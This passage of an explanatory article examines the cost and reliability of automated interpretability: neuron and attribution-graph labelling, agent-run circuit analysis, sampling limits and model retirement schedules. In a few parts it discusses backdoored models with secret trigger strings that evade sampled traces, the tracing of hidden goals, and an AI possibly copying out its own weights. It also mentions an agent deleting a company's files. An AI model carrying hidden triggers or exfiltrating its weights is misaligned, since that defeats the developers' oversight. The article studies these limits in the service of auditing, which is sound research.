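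Next, ADAG calculates how similar each pair of neurons is in their input lists (*a*) and in their output lists (*c*), on a scale where 1 means the same direction. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two scores as 2*ac*/(*a* + *c*). If two neurons respond to the same words but affect the answers differently, with *a* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1, the result is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. ADAG averages these results over all prompts in which both neurons appear, then sorts the neurons into however many clusters a person has chosen.

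One language model then describes the words that activate each cluster, and another describes the cluster's effect on the answers. To score a description, a simulator model reads it along with the prompts and predicts the numbers in the profile. Suppose a cluster's real effects on "Austin", "Texas", "Dallas" and "Oklahoma" are 8, −2, 0 and 1. If the simulator predicts 9, −1, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.98, an excellent score. ADAG generates several descriptions, keeps the best-scoring one of each kind, and has another model condense them into a short label.

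Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's, using eight groups of neurons that people had put together for the Dallas question. For inputs, the average scores were about equal, at 0.78 for the expert and 0.77 for the program. For outputs, the program scored higher, at 0.81 against 0.65. But it had 20 attempts at each description, and the best attempt was chosen using the same scoring method as the comparison. On the inputs of the "say Austin" group, the program scored 0.44 and the expert 0.67.

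A harder test used a prompt from a hurried user who has five leftover pills and can't remember which to take next. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. Arora's team traced 150 variants of this prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 clusters. They switched off or doubled individual clusters on the original prompt, generating 50 replies each time. With no cluster changed, 28% of the replies gave harmful advice.

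| Label of the cluster | Harmful replies with it off | Harmful replies with it doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The program found neurons that affect the model's behavior. The first label fits, since the model becomes much less safe without the cluster, although 21% of its replies then make no sense, compared with 5% normally. Other labels imply the opposite of the cluster's effect. Switching off "medication safety deflection" should have made harmful advice more common, but eliminated it. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the rate of harmful advice. With 50 replies per test, chance is unlikely to produce differences that large. The paper suggests that the "urgent medication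 reminders" cluster mostly handles following instructions in general.

The labels don't seem to be stable either. The paper's appendix has two sets of labels for what appear to be the same clusters of the capitals data, and cluster 0 is "western state capitals" in one and "Montana capitals" in the other. Someone who read only the labels could form a fluent but partly wrong account of the model.

### Grouping features for a few cents

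*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) presents a much simpler approach. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describes each feature from five example texts and the words the feature promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features by their descriptions and assigns the rest to those groups in batches. This cost about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585, whereas a researcher would need one to two hours.

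At that rate, annotating a feature costs about a tenth of a cent. If pruning left a tenth of the example prompt's 23,500 features, annotating its graph would cost about $2.40, and 1,000 such graphs for a long answer would cost $2,400. The 3,000 hours of human work would cost $300,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Even if longer prompts made the graphs several times larger, the program would be far cheaper than the human work.

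Patel and colleagues tested automatic grouping on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick out its one member from ten features. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups similar in size to the human ones, 67% for the human groups, and 22% for random groups. But a language model also wrote the descriptions of the human groups. The test therefore measures how similar the descriptions of a group's features are, and features with similar descriptions may still do different things in the model.

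On 100 questions like the Dallas one, the program found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 cases. It missed the step in two cases, and in the remaining case the pruned graph didn't contain it. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely. These questions are unusually easy to annotate because the expected intermediate step is known in advance. For arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known mechanism.

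*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups features by how they behave on four or five additional prompts. One feature in the Dallas graph was active at the word "is", as if it detected that word. On the other prompts it was active at "is", "as" and "the", always just before the word "capital", so the program labelled it as a feature for saying "capital".

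They then tested whether the groups could change the model's answer. For each of the other 49 states in turn, they suppressed that state's features and amplified those for Texas. The model answered "Austin" for 40 states with the program's Texas groups, for 38 with groups chosen by people, and for none with random features. Amplifying the most influential features regardless of their labels worked for only six.

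The results varied widely by subject. The swap succeeded 73% of the time across all pairs of states and 78% for book authors, but only 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names. These figures are on the high side, since the program could try different combinations of groups and different strengths and count the best result. Random features had the same advantage and never exceeded 8%, so the groups do contain real information about the model.

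### Agents that run their own experiments

The programs described so far follow a fixed routine. An AI agent can instead propose an explanation, design an experiment and revise its view. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested this on 84 small circuits, averaging about two parts each. Other researchers had compiled short programs into transformers to produce these circuits, so the role of each part was already known.

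With four different language models, the agents correctly sorted 67% to 79% of the parts into five types. Always choosing the most common type would have scored 44%. The agents' written descriptions were weaker, averaging at most 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents correctly identified what the whole circuit did 25% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. In a circuit from Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers, the best agent explained eight of ten parts correctly.

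The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations and then failed at testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but its code ran without errors only 52% of the time, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Khan and colleagues conclude that "reliable validation remains the key obstacle".

More recent models show a similar gap on a narrower task. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the feature, among 131,072 in a layer of Gemma 2 9B, that best represented a concept such as Portuguese text. The best agent's features separated relevant from irrelevant texts almost as well as features chosen by experts, scoring 92.9 against 98.9 out of 100. When the researchers used the features to steer the model towards the concept, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8.

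Part of the steering gap may come from the set-up. The agents could only measure activations, not test steering, before they submitted a feature, whereas some of the experts' features came from public collections of features for steering. But Tan and colleagues report that agents often misread the measurements they had.

More experiments don't necessarily improve the explanation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 analysed six circuits that people had already explained. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per attention head or feed-forward layer. A version that received a fixed set of results and answered in one go matched the published explanations about as well.

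### What a check takes

Matching published explanations was a poor test of the agent. Claude could list the parts of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small, and their roles, without seeing any experimental data. But adding heavy noise to the experimental results made the agent's answers much worse, so it wasn't working from memory alone. The published explanations also had flaws. One paper had described an attention head as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time.

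A simulator's score does not require human answers, but it is also weak evidence. Birardi and Paulo cite Heap and colleagues, who found that automatic scores for feature descriptions can be similar for trained models and models with random parameters. A description can therefore predict when a feature is active even if the feature has no useful role in the model.

Even causal tests can give different results with different judges. For the unmodified pills prompt, the researchers who discovered it reported harmful advice in 5.5% of replies, whereas Arora's team measured 28% with a different judge model and different instructions.

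Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs neither human answers nor a judge. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their parameters should barely change the model's output. By this measure, the published groupings scored better than the agent's average on all five circuits tested, and the agent's groupings scored better than random ones. The results varied considerably from run to run. The check can confirm that heads belong together, but not that their group has the right label.

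Changing the model and observing its answers gives stronger evidence and needs little computing. Birardi and Paulo ran 44,596 interventions. On the example model, that many would take about two GPU-hours at ten forward passes each, or about 30 GPU-hours, costing about $60, with the overhead seen earlier. Their test was possible because they had a ready supply of parallel questions, with 50 states and 50 known capitals. An auditor who asks why an agent deleted a file has no such supply and would have to invent the comparisons.

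For short prompts about familiar facts, the bottleneck seems to have moved from reading to checking. Grouping and labelling now cost cents, but the labels in the pills experiment and the agents' failed tests show that the output needs checking. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, which cost about $50 at their reported rate, and had another model select ten for people to read. Two of the ten were interesting. Nobody read the other 990, so it isn't known how many interesting graphs the selection missed.

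The evidence doesn't cover prompts whose graphs are uninformative, or models anywhere near a trillion parameters. None of these studies measured how many hours a person needs to verify an automatic explanation.

Checking a random sample would keep the human work manageable. If an analyst checks 59 randomly chosen explanations and finds no mistakes, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the explanations are wrong. At three hours each, the checks take 177 hours, or about a month, whether the program has explained 1,000 predictions or 100,000. Getting below 1% would take 299 checks and about 900 hours. These figures assume that the analyst never overlooks a mistake. They also apply to the explanations as a whole, so an auditor worried about one decision would still have to check its explanation.

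## From one prompt to the whole model

A correct trace shows why the model made one prediction after one prompt. Other prompts use other parts of the model, and sometimes the same parts for a different purpose. To understand the whole model, researchers can trace many prompts and combine the results, or describe every part once, regardless of which prompts use it.

### How much of the model one prompt uses

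The example prompt activates most of the model's experts, but each processes only about two tokens on average, which is hardly enough to show what it does. Prompts activate a much smaller share of features, with 100 tokens activating at most about 0.08% of the 30 million in Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder.

The parts that are active on one prompt may do something else on another. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the answer both when the question is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Someone who had traced only the Gospel question might label it a neuron for biblical names.

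Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) give two older examples in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. In a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model from Google, a neuron seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished on a different collection of sentences. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding which parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, were involved in one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those parts explained the model's performance less well.

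Because a model reuses features, tracing one prompt can sometimes help explain another. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features Haiku uses to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 also activate in text without a plus sign. One example was a journal citation, where the year follows from the volume number and the year the journal started. The trace of a sum therefore explains part of how the model completes a citation, but researchers had to examine the citation as well to learn this.

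### Adding up traces

Suppose people send the model a billion short prompts a day, a plausible load for a popular chatbot. The developer could in principle record them all, but the recordings would fill about 440 petabytes a day. Building an attribution graph for each prompt, at three GPU-hours apiece, would take 125 million chips running around the clock, so the developer can trace only a sample.

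| Who or what does the tracing | Prompts traced in a year | Share of the 365 billion prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 analysts, at three hours per graph | 60,000 | 1 in 6 million |
| 1,000 chips building attribution graphs | 2.9 million | 1 in 125,000 |
| 1,000 chips tracing neurons directly | 66 million | 1 in 5,600 |

Nobody would read most of the graphs in the last two rows, and every row counts only the first token of each answer. The analysts' graphs would also cover little of the model. If a readable graph contains 55 features, 60,000 graphs contain at most 3.3 million different features, or 11% of Haiku's 30 million. In practice they would contain far fewer, because common features would appear in many graphs.

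As with checking explanations, a random sample can still put a limit on how common a problem is. If a problem affects a share *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* random traces all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after 60,000 clean traces an analyst can be 95% confident that the problem affects fewer than 1 in 20,000 prompts. At a billion prompts a day, there could still be up to 50,000 bad cases daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million traces, or 5,000 working years of analysis. If a graph reveals the problem only a quarter of the time, the analyst needs four times as many traces.

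The calculation assumes that future prompts resemble the sampled ones. Someone who tampered with the training data could train a model to misbehave only when the prompt contains a particular string of ten letters. There are about 140 trillion such strings, so a sample of ordinary prompts would almost certainly not include that one, and the traces would look normal however carefully the analysts read them.

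Tracing may have a better chance of finding hidden goals. In the soup example from Lindsey's team, the model's hidden goal was active in the graph even though ordinary cooking features contributed more to the answer. Suppose such a goal decides the answer to one prompt in a million but is weakly active on one in a hundred. An auditor who only reads answers would need about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing one that the goal decided. 299 traces would give the same chance of including one where the goal is active, though the auditor would still have to recognise it. This is a good reason to trace prompts on which nothing seems wrong. Tracing them doesn't help with the ten-letter string, because the features that detect the string may not be active at all until somebody types it.

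Developers could use a program to flag suspicious answers for analysts to trace first, rather than choosing prompts at random. That would concentrate the work on problems visible in the answers, and people can find those problems without tracing.

### The price of labelling every neuron

Labelling every part of the model once avoids having to choose prompts to trace. The example model has 48.1 million neurons across all its experts. The real Kimi K2 has about 47.3 million, because its first layer uses an ordinary feed-forward layer instead of experts. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs often go with different kinds of text. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and label each one separately, so the example model has about 96 million poles to label.

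Patel and colleagues' automatic annotation cost about a tenth of a cent per feature. At the same price, describing every pole would cost $96,000. The describing program also needs texts that activate each neuron strongly, and finding them requires running the model on a large amount of text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, mention a corpus of 10 billion tokens for the model they studied. At full speed, the example model would process that much text in about 440 GPU-hours, for about $900, and the average routed expert would process 208 million of the tokens. Even at a tenth of that speed, this step would cost less than $10,000.

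A tenth of a cent pays for a single pass over a few examples, which may not be enough. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue that single-pass methods struggle to describe a neuron that responds to several concepts, and they instead use several AI agents working together. Tigges and colleagues also have agents run experiments on each neuron before describing it. Neither approach has a published price per neuron, so the middle two prices below are assumptions.

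| How each pole gets its description | Price per pole | Price for 96 million poles |
|---|---|---|
| One pass by a small language model | $0.001 | $96,000 |
| A short series of experiments by an agent | $0.10 | $9.6 million |
| A longer investigation by an agent | $1 | $96 million |
| A person, for one minute | $1.67 | $160 million |

The work in the bottom row, priced at $100 an hour, would take 890 working years. If an agent took five minutes per pole and 10,000 agents worked at once, they would finish in about 33 days. The developer of a trillion-parameter model could probably afford to label its neurons, since it would pay only once per model and even the longer investigation would cost less than the $140 million estimated earlier for the larger transcoder.

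### Whether neurons have jobs that fit a label

Labeling neurons is worthwhile only if a sentence can describe what most of them do. Cammarata argues that it can in his essay of 15 October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In his audit of Qwen3-32B, 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% don't yet make sense to his team.

Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how many of a neuron's weak activations the audit includes. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to sea voyages in general and steam engines. The audit also wrongly assigned unrelated functions to this neuron because the tool looked only at the text before each token, while the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary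 mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He had removed the overall figure from the essay but restored it because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to how neurons grow during training. A neuron that first detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Another responded mainly to "pr" but also to long, apparently random strings in web addresses. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that when he decoded the strings, they contained words with "pr". These cases suggest that some neurons look incoherent because nobody has found the connection. But a determined reader might easily find a connection that has nothing to do with what the neuron does, so descriptions need testing on new text.

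The essay's evidence from image models is firmer, because Cammarata changed the models as well as his interpretation of them. He added later design improvements to InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no readable neurons, and retrained it at the same size on the same data. In the retrained model, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks packed unrelated concepts together for lack of room, the smallest versions should have mixed them the most. Instead, they had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger version had separate neurons for particular cars. Cammarata judged the neurons' readability himself, and image models may not be a good guide to language models.

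In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, but both the tools and the standard for success changed, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed to the rise.

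Cammarata cites Kimi K3 as an example in his claim about models with trillions of parameters and leaves the details to a companion paper. That paper, by Tigges and colleagues, came out on 10 November and studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has about an eightieth as many parameters as Kimi K3. Its measurements support the general argument, but a trillion-parameter model needs its own audit.

Tigges and colleagues began by setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero on every forward pass. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, the probability of the right token fell by about 6% on average, for instance from 50% to 47%. Most neurons matter little at any given moment, so a description mainly has to cover the strong activations. The loss could still have risen much more on a few unusual tasks.

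They then sorted the situations in which each neuron is active by its role in them, based on which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes, and they concede that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

Finally, they tested their agents' descriptions. Given a description, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. This is an easy test because almost no random text is about Colorado. Comparing passages about Colorado with passages about Wyoming would be harder. Even with 95% accuracy, most of the passages the language model flags can be false alarms if the neuron is rarely active. If the neuron responds to one passage in 1,000 and the language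 model is right 95% of the time on both kinds, it will flag about 51 of every 1,000 passages, and about 50 of those will be false alarms.

Another of their tests switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage the method could have repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in the 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence for the descriptions, because a mere list of known examples would be unlikely to produce a stronger one.

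According to IBTimes UK, Nanda, at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but said it didn't significantly change the big picture. He also said that it defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still looked mixed to him. Cammarata partly anticipates this complaint in a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes. He says that he now thinks of neurons less as nouns than as "control flow", which lets some information through and blocks other information, and that whether a neuron has a single meaning is "almost the wrong question".

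That answer makes the theory more plausible but harder to refute. An audit could refute the claim that 90% of neurons have one meaning, but it would be unlikely to refute the claim that a neuron lets something through, since almost any neuron does. The companion paper's tests are more useful because they check whether a description predicts what the neuron will do, whatever one calls its meaning.

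Larger models may not be easier to read in every respect. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous researcher, applied the companion paper's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest. As models grow, labels might get narrower and clearer while the number of labels someone has to read to follow one prediction keeps rising.

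### From labels to connections

Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it goes on. He compares a network to a crossword, in which each answer limits what the neighbouring ones can be. Suppose nobody can tell what a neuron does, but its strongest inputs come from neurons labelled "Texas" and "city", and its output feeds neurons for "Dallas" and "Houston". It probably relates to Texan cities, and a quick test could confirm this. He suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most, because a researcher who looks for deception directly has to make sense of a few neurons surrounded by unlabelled ones.

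The idea is reasonable, and a developer could test it by checking whether later labels take less work to produce than earlier ones or are more accurate. But mistakes can spread the same way. If "Texas" is the wrong label, the guess about its neighbour will probably be wrong too, and the two will seem to confirm each other. The last step of Cammarata's argument is that this might be most of what interpretability needs, which he marks as highly speculative.

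Solving a crossword also requires seeing which squares are next to each other. For a neural network, this means knowing which parts influence which others. This would also help with Nanda's concern about combinations, since a list of labels doesn't show what two neurons do together.

Attribution graphs show such influences for one prompt. They change from prompt to prompt, because part of the influence passes through attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues also define a weight that stays the same for every prompt by counting only the direct route through the running sum:

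*V*(*s*→*t*) = Σ decoder(*s*, ℓ) · encoder(*t*)

A large positive *V* means that whenever the earlier feature *s* is active, it pushes the later feature *t* towards being active. Weights like this, which hold across prompts, are called global weights. Researchers can calculate them for neurons too, by multiplying the list that one neuron writes by the lists that a later one reads.

The example model has 1,830 pairs of layers with 788,480 neurons in each layer, which gives about 1.1 quadrillion pairs of neurons. One chip at full speed could compute the weights for all these pairs in about a day, and storing the weights would take 4.5 petabytes. But describing every connection at a tenth of a cent each would cost $1.1 trillion, so researchers need to find the ones that matter.

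Researchers can't simply take the largest connections, because of interference. The running sum has 7,168 numbers, so at most 7,168 lists can be perpendicular to one another, and the lists of the 48 million neurons that write to it have to overlap. Two random directions in a space of that size typically overlap by about 0.012, positive or negative, on a scale where 1 means they are the same. A neuron in the middle layer has about 24 million neurons before it, and if their directions were random, around 550 of them would overlap by more than 0.05 with what it reads. A real connection of that strength would be hard to pick out. Trained directions aren't random, so the true number could be quite different.

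Many accidental connections have no effect because the two parts they connect are never active on the same text. In their small research model, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the largest weights of a feature for saying the name of a game, and many of the connected features made no sense.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that networks pack many overlapping directions into the running sum but not into the neurons. She says that compressing both would create too much noise, and that the running sum needs the compression much more. If she's right, Cammarata could be correct about the neurons, and the connections between them could still be hard to read.

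To remove the accidental connections, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

adjusted weight = *V*(*s*→*t*) × average of *a*(*s*)*a*(*t*) / average of *a*(*t*)

The averages are taken over a large collection of text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature and a "chess opening" feature both have a weight of 1.5 into "Texas". If the average activation of "Dallas" is 0.4 when "Texas" is active and that of "chess opening" is 0, their adjusted weights are 0.6 and 0. In the researchers' game example, most of the top connections made sense after this adjustment. The researchers also used global weights to describe how Haiku adds small numbers in general, whereas a trace would cover only one sum.

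The adjustment can rank features too high just because they are active often. If a feature with a weight of 0.05 is almost always active at a value of 20, its adjusted weight is 1, which puts it above "Dallas". The adjustment also hides almost all suppression. When a familiar name switches off Haiku's "can't answer the question" feature, the two are not active together, so the product in the formula is zero, even though this connection decides whether the model answers.

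The averages also bring back the sampling problem. Consider again a model that misbehaves when it reads a secret ten-letter string. The feature that detects the string might have a weight of 1.5 into some harmful feature and reach an activation of 10. If it is active on only a millionth of the text that activates the harmful feature, its adjusted weight is about 0.000015, which puts it near the bottom of the list. If the text never contains the string, its adjusted weight is zero. The unadjusted weights include the connection, but alongside hundreds of accidental ones for every neuron. Labels also depend on the sampled text, since they come from the texts that activated each neuron. A detector for the secret string might get no label, or one based on ordinary text that activates it weakly.

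### Whether a model can be understood through its parts

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that any amount of this work would explain a large model. They compare such a model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. In such systems, they argue, the behaviour comes from countless weak interactions rather than a few mechanisms that people can grasp. They add that a model takes up terabytes, so any account short enough for a person to understand must omit nearly everything. The omissions will tend to include the unusual cases, where the risks often are.

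A complete set of labels would have to leave out much of the model's detail. A 20-word label takes up about 120 bytes, so 96 million of them would fill about 12 gigabytes, roughly a ninetieth of the space taken up by the example model's parameters.

But nobody needs to memorise the 12 gigabytes. A developer could search the labels when a model gives a strange answer about Colorado, just as engineers look up the part of a chip they are working on. The comparison with weather is also imperfect. Air molecules of the same kind are interchangeable, so averaging over them loses little that a forecaster needs, whereas training gives each neuron its own parameters. If neurons have distinct functions, it makes sense to examine them one by one.

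Shone and Dunlap offer some direct evidence that a computation can be spread out and still be readable. They confirm that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect. But the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact. A neuron's output also keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers don't need a new set of labels for each layer. And a single neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same moment in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, so a neuron with two uses, such as the John neuron, normally serves only one at a time.

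This is the best available answer to the objection, and it works well for familiar facts but helps little with unusual cases. If the companion paper's proportion held in the example model, about 78,000 neurons in the routed experts would be strongly active at every token. Even if only 1% of those were exceptions, that would be 780 neurons, and an average can't show whether they matter.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons. In representation engineering, researchers find the pattern that goes with, say, honesty, then measure or change it without labelling any neurons. This takes much less work. They judged the returns of the older approach to be "roughly nonexistent", though they wrote that in May 2025, before the neuron studies described here. Representation engineering also depends on examples, because researchers identify a pattern by comparing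 the model's activity on different prompts. A pattern for honesty that works on ordinary questions may fail on questions the model has been trained to lie about.

How much the missing cases matter depends on who is using the labels. Descriptions that are right 95% of the time could be very useful to a developer fixing a common mistake, because the mistake will appear in plenty of text on which to test the fix. An auditor looking for deliberate tampering has a harder job, because anyone who hides a trigger in a model will choose one that is unlikely to appear in the text used for labeling.

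## How long models stay in service, and how long tracing takes

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company stopped serving Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that Lindsey and colleagues traced, on 19 February 2026. They published their traces in March 2025, about five months after the date in the model's identifier and eleven months before Anthropic withdrew the model. Larger tracing jobs may not finish while their model is still in service, and some models are withdrawn much sooner.

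### Release and retirement dates

Developers publish the dates when they retire models from their APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software sends prompts to a model. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly don't list release dates alongside the retirement dates, but many of their model identifiers contain a date, such as claude-opus-4-1-20250805, and the public release usually came on that day or within a few weeks. Google lists both dates. The table below uses Google's release dates and the identifier dates for the other two companies.

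| Model | First date | End of service | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 October 2024 | 19 February 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first version | 24 May 2024 | 24 May 2025 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 |
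| GPT-4o, in ChatGPT | 13 May 2024 | 13 February 2026 | 21 |
| GPT-4o, first version, in the API | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-5, in the API | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 |

The three companies' lists give a full date for 27 retired general-purpose text models, excluding previews and specialised variants. Their median time in service is about 15 months. The median is 12 months for Google's nine models, 14 for Anthropic's eleven, and 21 for the seven in OpenAI's *Deprecations*. These medians are probably a little low, because they include a recent model only if its developer has already retired it. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, was still in service in early December 2026, nearly 14 months after its release.

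Model lifetimes have become shorter. Anthropic's three Claude 3 models, released in early 2024, lasted between 17 and 25 months, while the 2025 models it has retired lasted 12 to 14. *Nothing Lasts Forever*, an article on model retirements, cites an estimate that lifetimes have shrunk from 18–24 months to 6–12, but none of the 27 models lasted less than a year. The article also says Opus 4.1 lasted less than a year, although by Anthropic's dates it lasted exactly one.

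Previews can stay in service for much less time. Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists the Gemini 3 Pro preview with a release date of 18 November 2025 and a shutdown date of 9 March 2026, less than four months later.

A model can also leave an app and the API at very different times. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, brought it back after some subscribers objected, and removed it again in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day by then. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers kept it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, and two later versions remain in the API until January 2027.

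OpenAI removed the GPT-4.5 preview from its API in July 2025, less than five months after launch, but scheduled the model's removal from ChatGPT for 27 June 2026, according to its *Model release notes*. GPT-5.1, by contrast, lasted about four months in ChatGPT and should last more than 16 in the API.

Anyone planning a tracing project needs to know the minimum time a model stays in service as well as the median. In early 2026 a previous version of Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gave 5 August 2026 as the earliest possible retirement date for Opus 4.1, and Anthropic retired the model that day. Sonnet 4.5 stayed about two months past its earliest date. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, while OpenAI gives at least six months for most generally available models, unless safety or legal concerns require faster retirement. A team can therefore count on about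 a year with a new Claude model, but not on more.

A model leads the field for a much shorter time than it stays in service. Epoch AI puts the median time a model holds the lead at about seven weeks.

### What retirement ends

None of these dates means that the developer deletes the model. "Retired" can mean the end of service, the deletion of the parameters, the loss of outside access, or the point when nobody's decisions depend on the model any more. These can happen years apart, and some may never happen.

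Companies retire models mainly because keeping them in service costs money. Anthropic explains in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Storage costs very little by comparison. The example model fits on a one-terabyte disk, whereas keeping one copy ready for prompts takes about 16 chips, or $280,000 a year at two dollars per GPU-hour, and a popular model needs many copies.

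A developer can also keep a model available to some users after ending general service. OpenAI sometimes provides dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying subscribers of the Claude app, and to API users on request. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because researchers find it interesting, and hasn't promised to do the same for its other models.

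If a model's parameters were deleted, nobody could trace it further, because tracing requires rerunning the model with changed activations. A saved recording can't show what would have happened if a neuron had taken another value. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the parameters of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models it uses heavily inside the company from then on.

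Mowshowitz objects to that time limit in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. He thinks Anthropic could also arrange for someone else to take over the parameters if the company failed. Olle Häggström objects to the promise itself in *On model weight preservation*. He argues that if a model turned out to be dangerous enough to need an emergency shutdown, keeping its parameters might be reckless, because outsiders could steal them or an AI could copy them out. Someone replying to him suggests keeping such parameters offline and isolated, much as laboratories keep smallpox samples. An offline copy is enough for tracing, which requires chips and the parameters in the same room but no internet connection.

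Outside researchers cannot trace a closed model even while it is in service. When service ends, they can no longer repeat experiments on its answers or compare it with its successor. Anthropic lists this among the downsides of retiring models.

Models with public parameters, called open-weight models, don't have this problem. If Moonshot stopped serving Kimi K2, anyone with a copy and enough chips could still trace it. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small three years after its release, and Haklay and colleagues were still using it as a test case in 2026. Arora's team published its work on Llama 3.1 8B in April 2026, about 21 months after Meta released the model, which is longer than most of the 27 closed models stayed in service. Old models may need some software maintenance to run on new chips, but this takes much less work than the tracing.

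No official date marks when a trace stops being relevant. A customer choosing the best available model may lose most of their interest in a trace of the previous leader after seven weeks. But someone investigating why an agent deleted a company's files can use a trace for as long as the dispute lasts, even if the developer stopped serving the model long ago. If a successor has inherited the same flaw, the old trace may also help identify it.

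### Comparing the two times

A rough formula is enough to compare tracing with time in service:

*T* = *B* + *N* × (*m* + *r*) / *W*

*B* is the time it takes to build the tools for a model, *N* is the number of prompts, *m* and *r* are the machine time and reading time per prompt, and *W* is the number of workers. If *T* is longer than the model's time in service, taken here as the median of 15 months, the model is retired before the tracing is finished.

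Most of the inputs come from the earlier estimates for the 100-token prompt. An attribution graph takes 0.2 hours of machine time on 16 chips and three hours of reading, and an analyst works 150 hours a month. *B* is the least certain quantity. We assume that adapting the software, training the smaller transcoder and collecting example texts take three months in total, and that preparing for activation patching takes one. Exhaustive tests require no reading and the chips run day and night, so *W* is the number of chips.

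| Task | Workers | Tools | Work | Total | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
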